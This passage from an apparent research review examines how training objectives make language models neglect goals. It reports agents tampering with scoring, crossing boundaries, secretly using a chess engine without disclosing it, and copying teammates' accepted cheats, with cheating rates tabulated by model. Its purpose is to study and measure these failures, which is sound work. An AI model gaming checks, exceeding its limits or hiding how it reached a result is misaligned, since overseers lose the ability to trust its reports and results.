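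Wei and colleagues saw the effect on learning most directly when they trained in the opposite order, first on instructions and then on mathematics. At the start of the second stage, the model gave both right and wrong answers to 33.6% of the problems. Within 20 steps, this had dropped to 1.6%. The model always solved almost half of the problems and always failed on the rest, so there was little left for it to learn from. Training on instructions had also changed how it began its answers, and it often gave a result straight away instead of working through the problem. Controlling the opening changed how often the model could find a correct solution.

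A KL penalty didn't solve the problem. In runs that trained first on mathematics and then on instructions, the strongest penalty tested mostly preserved the model's mathematical ability but gave the smallest improvement in instruction following. The researchers ran each setting only once and observed the second stage on mathematics for only 20 steps, so the loss may not be permanent.

Training a model to follow instructions does not always make it worse at mathematics. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on following instructions, using checklists and a language model to score its answers, and the model's scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.0 to 4.3 points. Wei and colleagues checked instructions with fixed rules and found that performance in mathematics got worse, but the two studies also started from different models, so the scoring method may not explain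 the different results.

Training that rewards a model only for satisfying the constraints in an instruction can make its answers worse. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that responses with little real content can earn full reward from programs that check only the constraints. Published models trained this way satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. Adding a bonus based on the response's likelihood kept quality near or above its original level, which suggests that the objective caused the decline rather than a limit of the models.

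### Cheating rates in late 2026

Current agents vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures this on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The table combines its published rates with those Faisal reports from the same test.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
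| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is the same as in ODCV-Bench, but this is a coincidence, since the models and tests are different. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, and it shows that capable agents don't have to cheat often.

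These rates don't show why an agent cheats. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. An agent that tampers with its score may be pursuing that score very effectively, which is the opposite of GPT-4o mini accumulating penalties in BioBlue. An agent that crosses a boundary may have forgotten it, given it less weight than another goal, or never understood it.

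Misunderstanding can account for some cases. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of "your ability" to beat a strong chess program. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself. In five further attempts, the model read the file, used no engine and lost. It gave up winning once the rule was clear, which is hard to reconcile with a main goal that suppresses everything else. But the file also served as a reminder, and five games are a small sample. An innocent misreading is also less convincing because the model never mentioned the engine in its final answer in any of the first 20 attempts.

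Agents may also copy what they see. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents even copied a cheat labelled as rejected, although the label gave them no reason to expect a reward. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. If cheating increased when a designer put such a team under more pressure, some of the increase could come from agents copying one another.

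### What the four tests show

The table applies the reward, information and emphasis tests to the main results. None of these studies ran the shared-benefit test.

| Evidence | Would heeding the goal score higher? | Does the model use the information? | Does emphasis increase neglect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBlue | Yes, by the scores shown | Early in many runs, less later | Not tested |
| ODCV-Bench | No scores, but the rules forbid the violations | Usually recognizes violations afterwards | Slightly, with exceptions |
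| MathIF | The prompt requires it, but training gave no reward for it | More when the prompt repeats it | Not tested |
| Repeated attempts after mathematics training | Training gave no reward for it | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gray Swan's rates | Depends on the scenario | Rates can't show this | Rates can't show this |

BioBlue provides the clearest evidence of neglect, because anyone can calculate what the models lost. ODCV-Bench shows neglect only if the rules take priority over the target. Its scenarios strongly imply this, for example by telling the recruiting agent to adhere strictly to privacy laws and ethical guidelines, but they attach no numbers to the rules. The same violations might even have been optimal under the rewards that the models' developers used in training, because a grader that checks whether the agent met its target, but rarely checks how, would reward them.

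None of these results establishes shielding. ODCV-Bench comes closest. It reports a slightly higher violation rate under a direct demand and agents that recognize a violation afterwards, but a model that simply gives the target more weight could produce both results.

Four studies compared models before and after training and attributed the changes they found to it. *Soft-SVeRL* found a gain in mathematics. Yoon and colleagues found that training on constraints lowered the quality of answers, while Fu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found that training on mathematics made models worse at following at least some instructions. These losses fit the two simpler kinds of crowding out, in which the objective omits a goal or the learning process has too few successes to reinforce. The mathematics experiments used small models, and the neglected instructions covered details such as commas and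 word counts. A model might treat a safety rule differently, because developers usually train for safety directly.
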